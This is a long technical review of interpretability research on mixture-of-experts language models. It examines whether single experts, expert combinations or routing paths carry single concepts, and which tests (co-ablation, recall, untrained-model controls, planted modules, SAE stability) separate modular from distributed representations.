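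Zhou and colleagues also used their scores to shrink models, which tests whether the neurons matter. They removed half of the expert neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the router and all the experts in place. When they used texts from eleven groups to choose which neurons to keep, the model solved 4% of the problems in MBPP, a test of Python programming. When they used only the five groups of free writing, it solved 66.8%. The choice of neurons therefore strongly affected the model's ability to program in Python.

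Removing the least important neurons did less damage than removing the least important experts in one comparison but more in another, which suggests that neurons are not always the better unit. With a quarter of GLM-4.7-Flash removed, the better of two methods for choosing neurons averaged 71.9 over 11 tests, compared with 69.0 for REAP, which removes whole experts. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B removed, the better neuron method averaged 52.7, compared with 60.8 for REAP.

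## Meaning carried by combinations and sequences of experts

Labelling experts one at a time can mislead, even if each label fits nearly everything that activates its expert, because a combination of experts may have a meaning that none of them has alone. A commenter on *Interpretable by Construction* gave an example with two units, where (10, 0) means dog, (0, 10) means cat, and (10, 10) means bird.

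Suppose birds are rare, so that 98% of the tokens that activate the first unit are about dogs and 2% are about birds. A researcher who reads ten random examples has an 82% chance of seeing only dogs and labeling the unit "dog". The other unit would get the label "cat" in the same way. On a text about birds, both units are active, and the labels would suggest a text about a dog and a cat.

Cross-entropy training can favour such codes because combinations supply many extra states. OLMoE's router, for example, can choose 4.4 billion different sets of eight experts in each layer. The commenter suggested training the units to match a fixed target instead, such as a larger model's predictions. This might weaken the pressure towards such codes without removing it, since matching those predictions also requires telling many contexts apart. The post's author replied that up to 12 experts per layer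 can run on each token in the current design, so combinations could still carry meaning.

### Counting how often experts fire together

The author also proposed a test for joint codes. If two experts are monosemantic, the share of tokens on which both are active should be close to the product of their separate shares:

$$P(a \text{ and } b) \approx P(a)\,P(b).$$

This fails as stated because concepts are not independent in real text. Suppose one expert stands for "South" in place names and is active on 10,000 of ten million tokens, while another stands for "Dakota" and is active on 1,000. Under the product rule, both should be active together on only one token. If half the mentions of Dakota are of South Dakota, they are active together on 500. Each expert still has one meaning, and the pair means only what the two labels suggest. Bhalla and colleagues warn of the same confusion in SAEs,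 where units may fire together because they jointly represent something or because their concepts tend to appear together.

A joint code can also pass the test. If 9% of tokens are about dogs, 9% about cats and 1% about birds, each unit is active on 10% of tokens and both are active on the 1% about birds, which matches the product rule. Olah's dense code for colours and shapes also passes if all sixteen combinations are equally common, because its four neurons are then statistically independent, although none of them has a useful label.

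Routing also creates dependence between experts that has nothing to do with meaning. For example, Monet's active experts form rectangles in a grid, so some pairs must occur together. In *FLAME-MoE* (2025), a set of MoE models built for research, most pairs of experts rarely ran on the same token. But the highest chance that one expert would run, given that another did, rose from 0.38 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 18. Such frequent pairing could reflect a joint code, related concepts or two experts with similar functions.

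*Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) shows that joint activity can be misleading. Xu grouped attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer) by how often they focused on the same inputs, then switched off the most promising group in each test. In the dense model OLMo 1B, removing a group of five heads raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets of five from the same layer. In OLMoE, the grouping was statistically clear, but removing the group improved the model's predictions.

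### Switching off two experts at once

A better test measures what the model does with the pair. Let $D(a)$ be the drop in an output score when expert $a$ is switched off, $D(b)$ the drop for expert $b$, and $D(a,b)$ the drop when both are off. The interaction is

$$D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b).$$

The table shows three ways in which later layers might turn the activations $x_a$ and $x_b$, both equal to 10, into a score.

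| How the score depends on the pair | $D(a)$ | $D(b)$ | $D(a,b)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds its own part: $x_a + x_b$ | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Both are needed: $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_a + x_b - 10)$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 |
| Either is enough: $\min(x_a + x_b,\ 10)$ | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 |

The middle row shows a bird detector. Removing either unit destroys the code, so removing the other does no further damage. The bottom row shows two units that back each other up, which deleting one unit at a time would not reveal.

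Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, describe a large positive interaction in GPT-2 Small. Three attention heads help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Switching them off reduces Mary's lead over John only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight other heads compensate. The damage from switching off all eleven is 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

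### Interaction without a joint code

Two experts can have a nonzero interaction without sharing a code. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's effect generally depends on the rest of the model unless the later computation only adds the components' contributions. Transformers contain many steps that do more than add, including softmax. In the earlier backup example, the two experts each add 2 to the score of the correct answer. Their effects on the score are additive, but after softmax, removing either one lowers the answer's probability by 0.22 and removing both lowers it by 0.68, an interaction of 0.24. Normalisation, which rescales the whole vector before each layer, has a similar effect, because removing one expert changes the size of everything that remains.

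Negative interactions can arise when one component passes information to another. In the circuit that chooses "Mary", some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, and others use this to steer the model away from repeating it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction in all 36 pairs of one head from each group, and every one was negative. These heads depend on each other, but that doesn't make them a joint code in which the combination has a new meaning.

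Experts that run on the same token are also likely to overlap. Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, measured how much of a token's vector lies in the directions typical of each expert's inputs. A selected expert usually accounted for more of what its companions had left unexplained than the best rejected expert did. But in all 39 combinations of layer and routing position they tested, this advantage was smaller with the expert's actual companions than with alternative ones. If experts work on overlapping parts of the input, their combined effect may well differ from the sum of their separate effects, whatever each one means. Adding the extra experts still improved next-token prediction in 24 of 39 comparisons, with the other 15 inconclusive, so experts can be useful even when they overlap.

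Studies should therefore compare the interaction of a suspected pair with that of random pairs from the same layers, using only tokens on which both experts are active. The random pairs should have similar routing weights and individual effects, and run together about as often. If the suspected pair still stands out, ordinary nonlinearity is an unlikely explanation, though backups and chains of dependence remain possible.

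The interaction test can also miss a joint code. Later layers could compute the scores in the animal example by addition alone, as $x_a - x_b$ for dog, $x_b - x_a$ for cat and $x_a + x_b - 10$ for bird. The highest score is correct in all three cases, yet the interaction in the bird score is zero. Measuring the probability of "bird" would reveal the code, but the result would also include the extra interactions that softmax creates.

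The errors that deletions cause would be stronger evidence. Switching off the first unit on a text about birds turns (10, 10) into (0, 10), so the model should start to predict words about cats, even if the text never mentions them. Normalisation or a missing backup would be unlikely to cause that error.

Redundancy makes such tests harder to interpret. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one OLMoE layer at a time. In the layers they tested among the first ten, removing seven raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats and removing seven raised it by 0.431. A near-zero interaction in the earlier layers could therefore mean that the rest of the model compensated for the missing experts.

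Testing pairs also leaves out larger combinations. Twelve active experts form 66 pairs but 4,083 groups of two or more. Gong and colleagues avoid testing every group by removing a chosen set of components and measuring how the effect of each remaining component changes. They prove that this change is the sum of all interactions between the component and members of the set, however many members are involved. A researcher still has to choose which set to remove, and interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

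### What the router can read

The combinations described so far consist of experts active on one token in one layer. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the meaningful unit is the expert path, the sequence of experts that a token passes through from layer to layer.

Their argument starts from the fact that a router can read only a small part of a token's hidden state $h$. If the rows of a matrix $R$ are the router's vectors for the experts, the scores are $Rh$. Any part of $h$ that is perpendicular to all the rows leaves every score unchanged. The hidden state therefore splits exactly into a part the router reads and a part it cannot:

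$$h = h_{\text{vis}} + h_{\text{blind}}, \qquad R\,h_{\text{blind}} = 0.$$

In gpt-oss-20b, $h$ has 2,880 coordinates and each layer has 32 experts, so each layer's routing depends on at most 32 directions of $h$, and at least 2,848 directions have no effect on it. The selected experts receive all of $h$.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey trained simple classifiers on two parts of each token's representation in six MoE models: the part the router can read and the part it cannot. Information about a token's language, identity and position was mostly in the part the router cannot read, especially in the middle layers. This may be partly because the unread part has many more dimensions.

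The readable part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time, as it should, but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. The unread part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time. The paper concludes that experts turn content the current router ignores into signals for the next one, so that successive routers sort tokens by different properties. It also says the readable part contains almost no information about the next choice. That overstates the result, because 35% is well above chance. With at least 32 experts, guessing would succeed at most about 3% of the time if the router used them evenly.

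### Tokens that share a path

If each layer sorts tokens coarsely by a different property, nine layers together could sort them finely. To test this, researchers ran gpt-oss-20b on about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish. They recorded the highest-scoring expert in each layer from 8 to 16, and grouped tokens that had the same nine experts in the same order.

One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and a Chinese word for blood lipids. In a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons followed visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked the type of a variable in Python code. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey conclude that paths are monosemantic even though single experts are polysemantic. Lasy and colleagues also found that no single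 concept captures what an expert does.

They then looked for the source of this structure. At each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using either the readable part of the hidden state, the unread part or the whole vector. They grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer, drew 100 groups of each kind, and counted the distinct tokens among ten examples from each group. The average was 4.3 for the readable part, 1.1 for the unread part and 1.4 for the whole vector. Groups based on the unread part mostly repeated one word, while groups based on the readable part contained different words with a similar function.

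This is good evidence that routers sort tokens by something more abstract than the word itself. It is weaker evidence that paths are monosemantic, because the comparison used clusters of hidden states instead of actual expert paths, and the count measures variety rather than monosemanticity. At least 95% of the groups of every kind passed an automatic check for interpretability, so the check does not distinguish paths from the other groupings. Nine choices among 32 experts allow 35 trillion paths, and any filter that narrow will tend to produce coherent groups, whatever it is based on.

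The examples also address only one criterion for monosemanticity, coherent inputs. They don't show whether most uses of "overseas" take the same path or are spread across hundreds of others.

### Forcing a token onto a path

Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, tested whether paths affect what a model does. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they found the expert that most often ranked first on tokens expressing a concept. They then added a constant to that expert's routing score in a range of layers while the model generated text. The router still chose the other seven experts in each layer. For comparison, they did the same with a path of randomly chosen experts.

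Forcing a colon in Python code onto the path for clock times raised the share of digits in the continuation from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a random path. But the printed examples include strings such as "188108824081", which is not a time, so the path seems to have led the model to write digits more than to write times.

Part of the effect came from the text the model had already written. Forcing the path for only the first token raised the share of digits to 0.21, and forcing it for the first four tokens raised the share to 0.60. Once the model has written a few digits, more digits become likely even without the intervention.

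Paths for topics had a subtler effect. Athmaram and colleagues built a religion path from Chinese words and applied it to 60 neutral English prompts. The probability of English religion words was 7.1 times as high as with a random path, which supports the claim that paths group tokens across languages. However, the generated text barely changed. Athmaram and colleagues suggest that this is because concept words do not reinforce themselves as digits do. The low absolute probability may be enough to explain it, since it rose from 0.0012 to only 0.0083 per token. At that rate, only about one in six 20-token continuations would contain a religion word.

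Six of the nine concepts tested (medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time) had no reliable effect. Religion and money had strong effects, and law had a weak one. The nature path lowered the odds of nature words by about a third, relative to a random path, and made the odds of religion words about five times as high. Tokens about nature may share experts, but what those experts add together is evidently not just "nature". Labeling the path by the tokens that take it would have led to the wrong prediction about its effect.

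The forced paths also gave the top expert more weight than natural ones do. Its routing weight is normally about 0.42, and the intervention raised it to about 0.96. When Athmaram and colleagues set the weight to 0.42 before the model rescaled it, the religion path still raised religion words to 3.45 times their normal probability. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. In the clock-time experiment, a constant of 6 already put the chosen expert first in every steered layer, but increasing it to 8 raised the probability of time-related tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. The sequence of top experts was the same in both cases, so it cannot fully describe what the model computed.

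The religion effect was much weaker in OLMoE (1.3 times that of the random path), and in DeepSeek-V2-Lite it was smaller than that of the random path (0.2 times). These figures are hard to compare because the models weight their experts differently. In Qwen3, removing a single expert from a path the model had chosen itself caused no reliable loss specific to the concept. Athmaram and colleagues did not remove whole paths, so their results show that a path can influence the output, but not that the model normally relies on it.

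### The cost of labelling paths

Labelling every path is much harder than labelling every expert. A model with 24 layers of 16 experts has only 384 experts, but about $10^{29}$ possible paths, even if we count only the top expert in each layer. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) ran such a model on 7.18 million tokens and observed 6,263,708 different paths. At least 85% of those paths must have occurred exactly once, because there were too few tokens for more of them to repeat.

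Researchers have almost no basis for labelling a path that occurs only once, and more text would mostly bring new paths. The share of tokens whose path occurred only once is a standard estimate of the chance that the next token takes an unseen path, and here it is at least 74%. A list of labelled paths would therefore give little information about which paths the model might take on unfamiliar text, where claims about hidden knowledge or dangerous behaviour matter most.

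Shorter paths, such as those through the nine-layer band that Ye, Yuan and Sharkey studied, recur more often but distinguish fewer concepts. Choosing a path length, like choosing the size of an SAE, therefore also sets how finely concepts are divided. Counting all the active experts, not just the top one, would make the problem far worse. Gu and colleagues' model runs four experts per layer, which allows about $10^{78}$ sequences of expert sets.

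If each step in a path had its own meaning, 288 labels would be enough to interpret all 35 trillion paths in gpt-oss-20b, one label for each expert in the nine layers. Likewise, eight labelled neurons are enough to interpret every combination of colour and shape in Olah's compositional code. But if single experts are polysemantic, as Ye, Yuan and Sharkey argue, labelling each expert would not be enough. A path would then resemble the dense code, in which only the whole pattern has a meaning.

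Even a perfect label for a path would leave out much of the information the model represents about a token. "Cholesterol" and "sugar" can take the same path, but the model still has to represent them differently. The difference must lie in the experts' input and output vectors, including the part that has no effect on the router. Paths are also harder to test by deletion than single experts, because each expert on a path is also part of many other paths.

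The best argument for interpreting paths is that a model may need far fewer of them than it uses. Gu and colleagues found that common paths often specialise in recognisable kinds of token, such as names, punctuation or verbs of speech. They also trained a model whose layers share a router, identified its most common paths early in training, and then restricted it to those. With 500 paths, the model averaged 48.86% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.71% without the restriction. Researchers could plausibly label 500 paths. But each path would handle about one token in 500 on average, so the labels would probably describe broad kinds of token, while the experts themselves made the finer distinctions.

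## Tests that separate single-concept modules from distributed representations

A neuron or expert that is part of a distributed representation can look like a single-concept module on almost any one test. For example, it may fire only on coherent inputs but supply only a small part of what the model represents about them. The expected results differ between the two cases, and the table compares them for six tests.

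| Test | A single-concept module predicts | A distributed representation predicts | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity over the whole activation range | Weak firings concern the same concept as strong ones | Other concepts appear as the activation falls | Lists of top examples, balanced samples |
| Recall across wordings and languages | The unit fires on nearly every mention | Each unit catches some mentions, and a group catches the rest | Test phrases that are too alike, or a label broader than the unit's concept |
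| Ablation (necessity) | The model handles the concept much worse | Other units carry most of the pattern, so little changes | Backups hide a module, and a bottleneck looks like a store |
| Activation (sufficiency) | The concept affects the output | The effect is weak or mixed without the rest of the pattern | Unnaturally strong activation |
| Side effects | Unrelated concepts are unharmed | Other concepts that use the unit suffer | Testing too few other concepts |
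| Stability across training runs | A matching unit returns | Different units share out the same information | Units for single words return easily, and a new run may divide concepts differently |

### Rare concepts in ordinary text

Suppose a concept occurs in 0.1% of tokens, and a unit fires on 95% of those tokens and on 1% of all others. On a test with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, 99% of the unit's firings are correct and its F1 is 0.97. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the concept occurs 1,000 times and the unit fires on 950 of them. But it also fires on 9,990 of the other 999,000 tokens, so only about 9% of its firings are correct.

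| Concept's share of the sample | Share of firings that are correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.97 |
| 15% | 94% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 49% | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.16 |

For 90% of its firings in ordinary text to be correct, the unit could fire on only about one in 9,500 of the other tokens. That would be a huge improvement, but it would raise F1 on the balanced test only from 0.969 to 0.974.

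Balanced samples are common. *The Expert Strikes Back* used them for both its probes and its labels. Lasy and colleagues used a stricter test in which 15% of passages were positive, but a rare concept appears far less often than that. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. This number doesn't depend on how rare the concept is, so it has the same limitation as a balanced sample, whatever share of the examples is positive.

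A unit can have many false alarms without being polysemantic. The 9,990 extra firings could be faint activations scattered over all kinds of text, which later layers might ignore. Or they could all be on Korean text, in which case the unit responds to a second concept that accounts for ten times as many firings as the first. The only way to find out is to read a random sample of the firings, including weak ones.

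### Object detectors that miss most of the objects

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units. They worked mainly with AlexNet, an early network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and recorded its responses to the 721,536 photographs it classified correctly. Unit 1199 in one of its late layers looks like a detector for Monarch butterflies on some measures but not others.

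| Measure for Monarch butterflies | Unit 1199 |
|---|---|
| Share of Monarchs among its 60 strongest photographs | 98% |
| Class selectivity index | 0.92 |
| Share of all Monarchs that reach the top 60 | 5% |
| Informedness at the best threshold | 0.82 |
| Share of photographs above that threshold that are not Monarchs | 96–99% |

The top 60 photographs are equivalent to a printed list of top tokens. They contain 59 Monarchs. But the network classified 1,241 Monarchs correctly, and 72 of those didn't activate the unit at all.

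The class selectivity index compares the unit's average activation on Monarchs, $\mu_A$, with its average on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

$$\frac{\mu_A - \mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A + \mu_{\neg A}}.$$

A value of 0.92 means that the average Monarch photograph activates the unit 24 times as strongly as the average other photograph. The ratio is this high even though roughly 120,000 other photographs also activate the unit, because nearly 600,000 more leave it at zero and lower the second average.

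Informedness adds the share of Monarchs above a threshold to the share of other photographs below it, and subtracts one. Like a balanced test, it ignores the fact that only one photograph in 580 is a Monarch, which is why a score of 0.82 can go with so many false alarms. (Gale and colleagues put the false alarms above 99%, but their other figures imply at most 98.7%.)

They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors, but concede that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. They think unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. If so, the label "Monarch butterfly" is wrong, but the results don't show that the unit is polysemantic, because it might respond to a single visual pattern that has no name.

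Some networks do contain perfectly selective units. Gale and colleagues describe earlier work by Bowers and colleagues, who found units in small recurrent networks that responded more strongly to every word containing a particular letter than to any word without it. These units appeared when the network had to recall a series of words, but not when it processed words one at a time. Bowers and colleagues suggest that overlapping patterns would blend ambiguously when the network held several words in memory at once, so training favours selective units. The networks were tiny, so it is unclear whether the same pressure matters in a language model.

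### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists have disputed since the 1960s whether single brain cells stand for single things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* recounts that Lettvin imagined a cell that responds to one's grandmother, and that Konorski proposed something similar at about the same time. Researchers recording from epilepsy patients later found a cell that responded to different pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. But it didn't respond when she was next to Brad Pitt, and it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*.

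Journalists were quick to call such cells grandmother cells. Barwich reports in *The Value of Failure in Science* that Quian Quiroga, whose team recorded them, doesn't believe they are grandmother cells, at least in the original sense. Bowers defended the idea in 2009 and replied in 2010 to criticism from Plaut and McClelland and from Quian Quiroga and Kreiman. His strict definition, quoted in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, requires that the cell code for one familiar thing and "not directly contribute to the representation of anything else".

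Showing someone a few dozen pictures can't establish that a cell responds to only one concept. Suppose a person knows 10,000 things and each cell responds to 50 of them, which is a sparse distributed code. If an experimenter shows 100 of the things at random, about 61% of cells will respond to none of them, 30% to exactly one and 9% to two or more. So 77% of the cells that respond at all will seem to respond to a single thing, even though each responds to 50.

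The number of cells sampled also matters. If the experimenter records 100 cells out of a million, and each thing has only one cell, the chance of finding a cell for at least one of the 100 pictures is about 1%. Finding several would suggest that many cells respond to each thing. Those cells could still be duplicates with one meaning each, so the result counts more against one cell per thing than against cells with a single meaning.

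Language model researchers can avoid both problems because they can record every unit on as much text as they like. But they reintroduce the first problem if they print only an expert's ten strongest tokens.

Part of the dispute is about definitions. A commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science* argues that a cell whose activity has a meaning of its own can't belong to a population code, because single cells in such a code have no meaning by definition. Olah's compositional code is a counterexample, since its neuron for "red" has a clear meaning and is also part of the pattern for a red circle. A neuron can therefore be selective for one component while the representation of the whole is distributed, so a researcher has to say whether a claim is about the component or the whole.

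### The same concept in other words

Recall is a good way to detect a representation spread over many units, because each unit may fire on a coherent set of inputs but miss others that express the same concept. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* measured this with HowNet, a database that tags English words with elements of meaning. For each element, the researchers searched all layers of a model for the SAE unit whose activating words best matched the tagged words. In three models, the best unit fired on only 23–27% of the tagged words on average, and 62–69% of the words that activated it carried the tag.

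Combinations of 54 to 62 units, on average, detected 95–99% of the words with about the same precision. The researchers built each combination by adding whichever unit most improved the match to the word list, so part of the gain may come from fitting that list. Choosing the units on half of the words and testing them on the other half would show how much of the gain comes from this fitting.

When a unit has low recall, it may represent something narrower than its label, or the concept may be distributed across several units. The pattern of misses can help show which. If expert 73,329 activates on every U.S. state named in English and none named in Chinese, its concept is probably "names of U.S. states in English". If it misses half of the mentions with no pattern that anyone can find, the concept is probably distributed. Translated copies of the same documents would make a good test set,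 since they would mention the same states in every language.

### Switching units off and on

Interventions can also mislead, even when they show a clean effect. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, neuron 2 goes up for HTTP requests, goes down for Korean and doesn't change for citations. The table shows how setting the neuron to zero affects the model's readings.

| Text | Correct reading, intact | Correct reading, neuron 2 off | New false reading |
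|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP requests | 1 | 0.25 | Korean, 0.25 |
| Citations | 1 | 1 | None |
| Korean | 1 | 0.25 | HTTP requests, 0.25 |

Setting the neuron to 1 with nothing else active produces a reading of 0.87 for HTTP requests and zero for citations and Korean text. A researcher who tested only HTTP requests and citations would therefore find the neuron necessary and sufficient for HTTP, with no side effects. Only the test on Korean text reveals the neuron's second role. Researchers should therefore choose concepts for a side-effect test from everything that raises or lowers a unit's activation, as well as from the subjects in a standard exam.

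Ablation tests need a matched comparison group, because switching off any active unit may do some damage. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) compares each labelled group of units with random groups that have the same number of units in the same layers and meet the same selection conditions, so that the groups differ only in their link with the concept. For a single expert, a fair match would be another expert that runs on the same tokens with a similar routing weight. If an ablation has little effect, the researcher also has to check whether other units compensated for the loss, for instance by testing pairs of units for interactions.

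### Labelling an untrained model

Researchers once scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent activity because they deliberately omitted a standard statistical correction. A similar test for language models is to label the units of an untrained model and check whether the method still finds apparent concepts.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on trained Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote labels for 100 units from each SAE and used each label to judge which marked tokens activated the unit. The labels scored about as well for random weights as for trained ones, especially in the larger models. They scored near chance only when the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

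Replies in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accept the result but attribute it to the scoring method. An untrained model still gives each word its own vector, so an SAE can find units that fire on a single word. Those units are the easiest to label, and one commenter notes that all three units sampled from random models in the paper's appendix were single-word units. The thread also quotes Bricken and colleagues, who tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023 and found many single-word units but could make little sense of the others.

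Heap and colleagues' measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each unit's activation spread across tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, while in random models the units continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. They also say they aren't claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Their result undermines high average label scores as evidence of learned concepts, but it doesn't undermine a label that covers many different wordings.

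Other measures do separate trained models from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for 175 features in the raw coordinates of three models. No features reached the detection threshold in the untrained copies of two models, and 11 did in the untrained copy of the third.

The tokens printed for Monet's "Cartilage" expert all come from one word. Identical words start with identical vectors, so even an untrained router will tend to send them to the same experts. Labelling the experts of an untrained Monet would show how many such examples to expect without any learning. The Bayesian expert would be harder to explain without learning because its routing depends on context, although an untrained attention layer also passes along some context.

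A different control randomises the SAE instead of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fixed parts of the SAE at random values and trained the rest. When a probe could use five units to detect a concept, these SAEs did only 3–8% worse than fully trained ones. On artificial data with known features, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variation. Passing a test that a partly random SAE can nearly pass is weak evidence that a normal SAE's units match the model's own.

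### Planting a module and looking for it

The opposite control is a model in which researchers have put a concept in a known place. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) describe a way to do this in *Gradient Routing*. Training normally uses each example to adjust all the weights, but gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments so that chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network.

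In its simplest experiment, "Gradient Routing: Masking Gradients to Localize Computation in Neural Networks" trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. During training, digits 0 to 4 could update the encoder only through the first half of this code, and digits 5 to 9 only through the second half. A new decoder was then trained to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half. It reproduced 5 to 9 but gave nearly the same output for every image of 0 to 4. This is a more direct test than deletion because it checks whether any useful information about a digit remains outside its assigned half.

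Cloud and colleagues also trained a language model with 303 million parameters so that, in layers 6 to 18, training on the word "California" updated only the weights that write to one coordinate of the model's main vector. Afterwards, adding a number to that coordinate made the model write about California, which is good evidence of sufficiency. But the tokens most closely aligned with the coordinate also include "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Florida", which had no such restriction in training. Cloud and colleagues welcome this as a sign that the method captures a broader concept from narrow labels. However, the coordinate assigned to one state ended up representing something closer to "American states", so even when a unit is assigned a concept in training, researchers need to test what it represents.

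In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a variant called selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. Articles labelled as biology could update only the reserved part. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched off the reserved part during training so the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

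They tested whether the knowledge of biology was really gone by retraining the models on a mixture of biology and other text and counting the steps until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| How the researchers removed biology | Steps to recover it |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving biology articles out of training | 325 |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 |
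| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

The masked model relearned biology no faster than models that had never seen the biology articles, so little of the subject can have remained outside the reserved part. The masked model was also slightly worse at general text, as if it had been trained with about 5% less computation, and this may have slowed the relearning. Retraining on biology is an easier test than Deeb and Roger's, which measures whether facts left out of the retraining come back.

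The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a smaller model trained on stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. What the model learned from the unlabelled Spanish had mostly gone to the reserved part, although the method didn't force it there.

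These experiments show that a language model can store its knowledge of a subject in a small, removable module. They don't show that training produces such modules unless it is designed to. Biology is also far too broad to count as a single concept at most useful levels of detail, and the 64 reserved neurons in a layer may each respond to several topics within it.

Planted modules are most useful for checking the tests. If the rule that selected Monet's biology experts failed to pick out the reserved neurons in Shilov and colleagues' model, its failure to find a module in another model would be weak evidence that none exists there. Researchers could also route two unrelated subjects, such as biology and Portuguese, to the same neurons. A test that identified those neurons as a single-concept module would be too lenient.

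### Whether the same units come back

If SAE units are the model's own parts, training a new SAE on the same model should find them again. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs with 131,000 units on one layer of Llama 3 8B, using different random starting weights. The SAEs shared only 30% of their units.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and calculated how often each unit reappeared in the others. They counted two units as the same if the cosine similarity of their output directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of units reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable units damaged the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones, and the unstable units'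 labels more often described fragments of words.

As a group, the unstable units occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. The SAEs found the plane but divided it differently each time. This resembles the circle of weekdays, where the plane is well defined but no single pair of axes is the right one.

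Stability also distinguishes untrained models from trained ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few units were stable, although the units' labels could still score well. But researchers can increase stability without improving the explanation. One older SAE design had almost no unstable units but reconstructed the model's activations less accurately.

All of these experiments retrain the SAE and leave the language model unchanged. Monet has no separate SAE, so a comparable test would require training Monet itself several times. A negative result would also mean something different, because each expert in the first Monet could still represent a single concept even if a second Monet divided its knowledge among experts differently. That result would count against the idea that language has one natural division into experts, and labels from one model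 would be useless for the next.

### Stability and monosemanticity in *Representational Atoms*

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports that stability and monosemanticity go together, with a Spearman correlation of 0.71. (This correlation compares rankings, and 1 would mean that the two rankings agree perfectly.) But here "stability" has nothing to do with repeated training. It measures whether the units' directions are distinct enough for an activation vector to have only one sparse decomposition. If at most $K$ units are active at once, and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions, a unique decomposition is guaranteed when

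$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}.$$

With 10 active units, no overlap may exceed 0.053, and with 50, the limit is 0.010. Real SAEs always contain a few pairs that overlap more than these limits allow, so the researchers replaced the largest values of $K$ and $\mu$ with quantiles. The stability score is the highest quantile at which the inequality still holds. A score of 0.9 means the inequality holds for the values of $K$ and $\mu$ that cover 90% of inputs and 90% of pairs.

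The study measured monosemanticity by sampling 10 units from each SAE and up to 10 inputs that activated each unit. A language model, with manual checks, found the largest group of those inputs that shared one concept, and the unit's score was the fraction of its sampled inputs in that group. For image models, people did the scoring. Sampling from all the activating inputs is better than using only those that activate the unit most strongly, and it avoids the base-rate problem because every sampled input activates the unit. But the score measures only whether those inputs share a concept, not whether the unit reliably detects it.

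The 40 points behind the correlation come from five SAE designs, each applied to eight combinations of model and dataset. Each point is an average over several layers or stages of a model. The correlation was also positive within each combination, but ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

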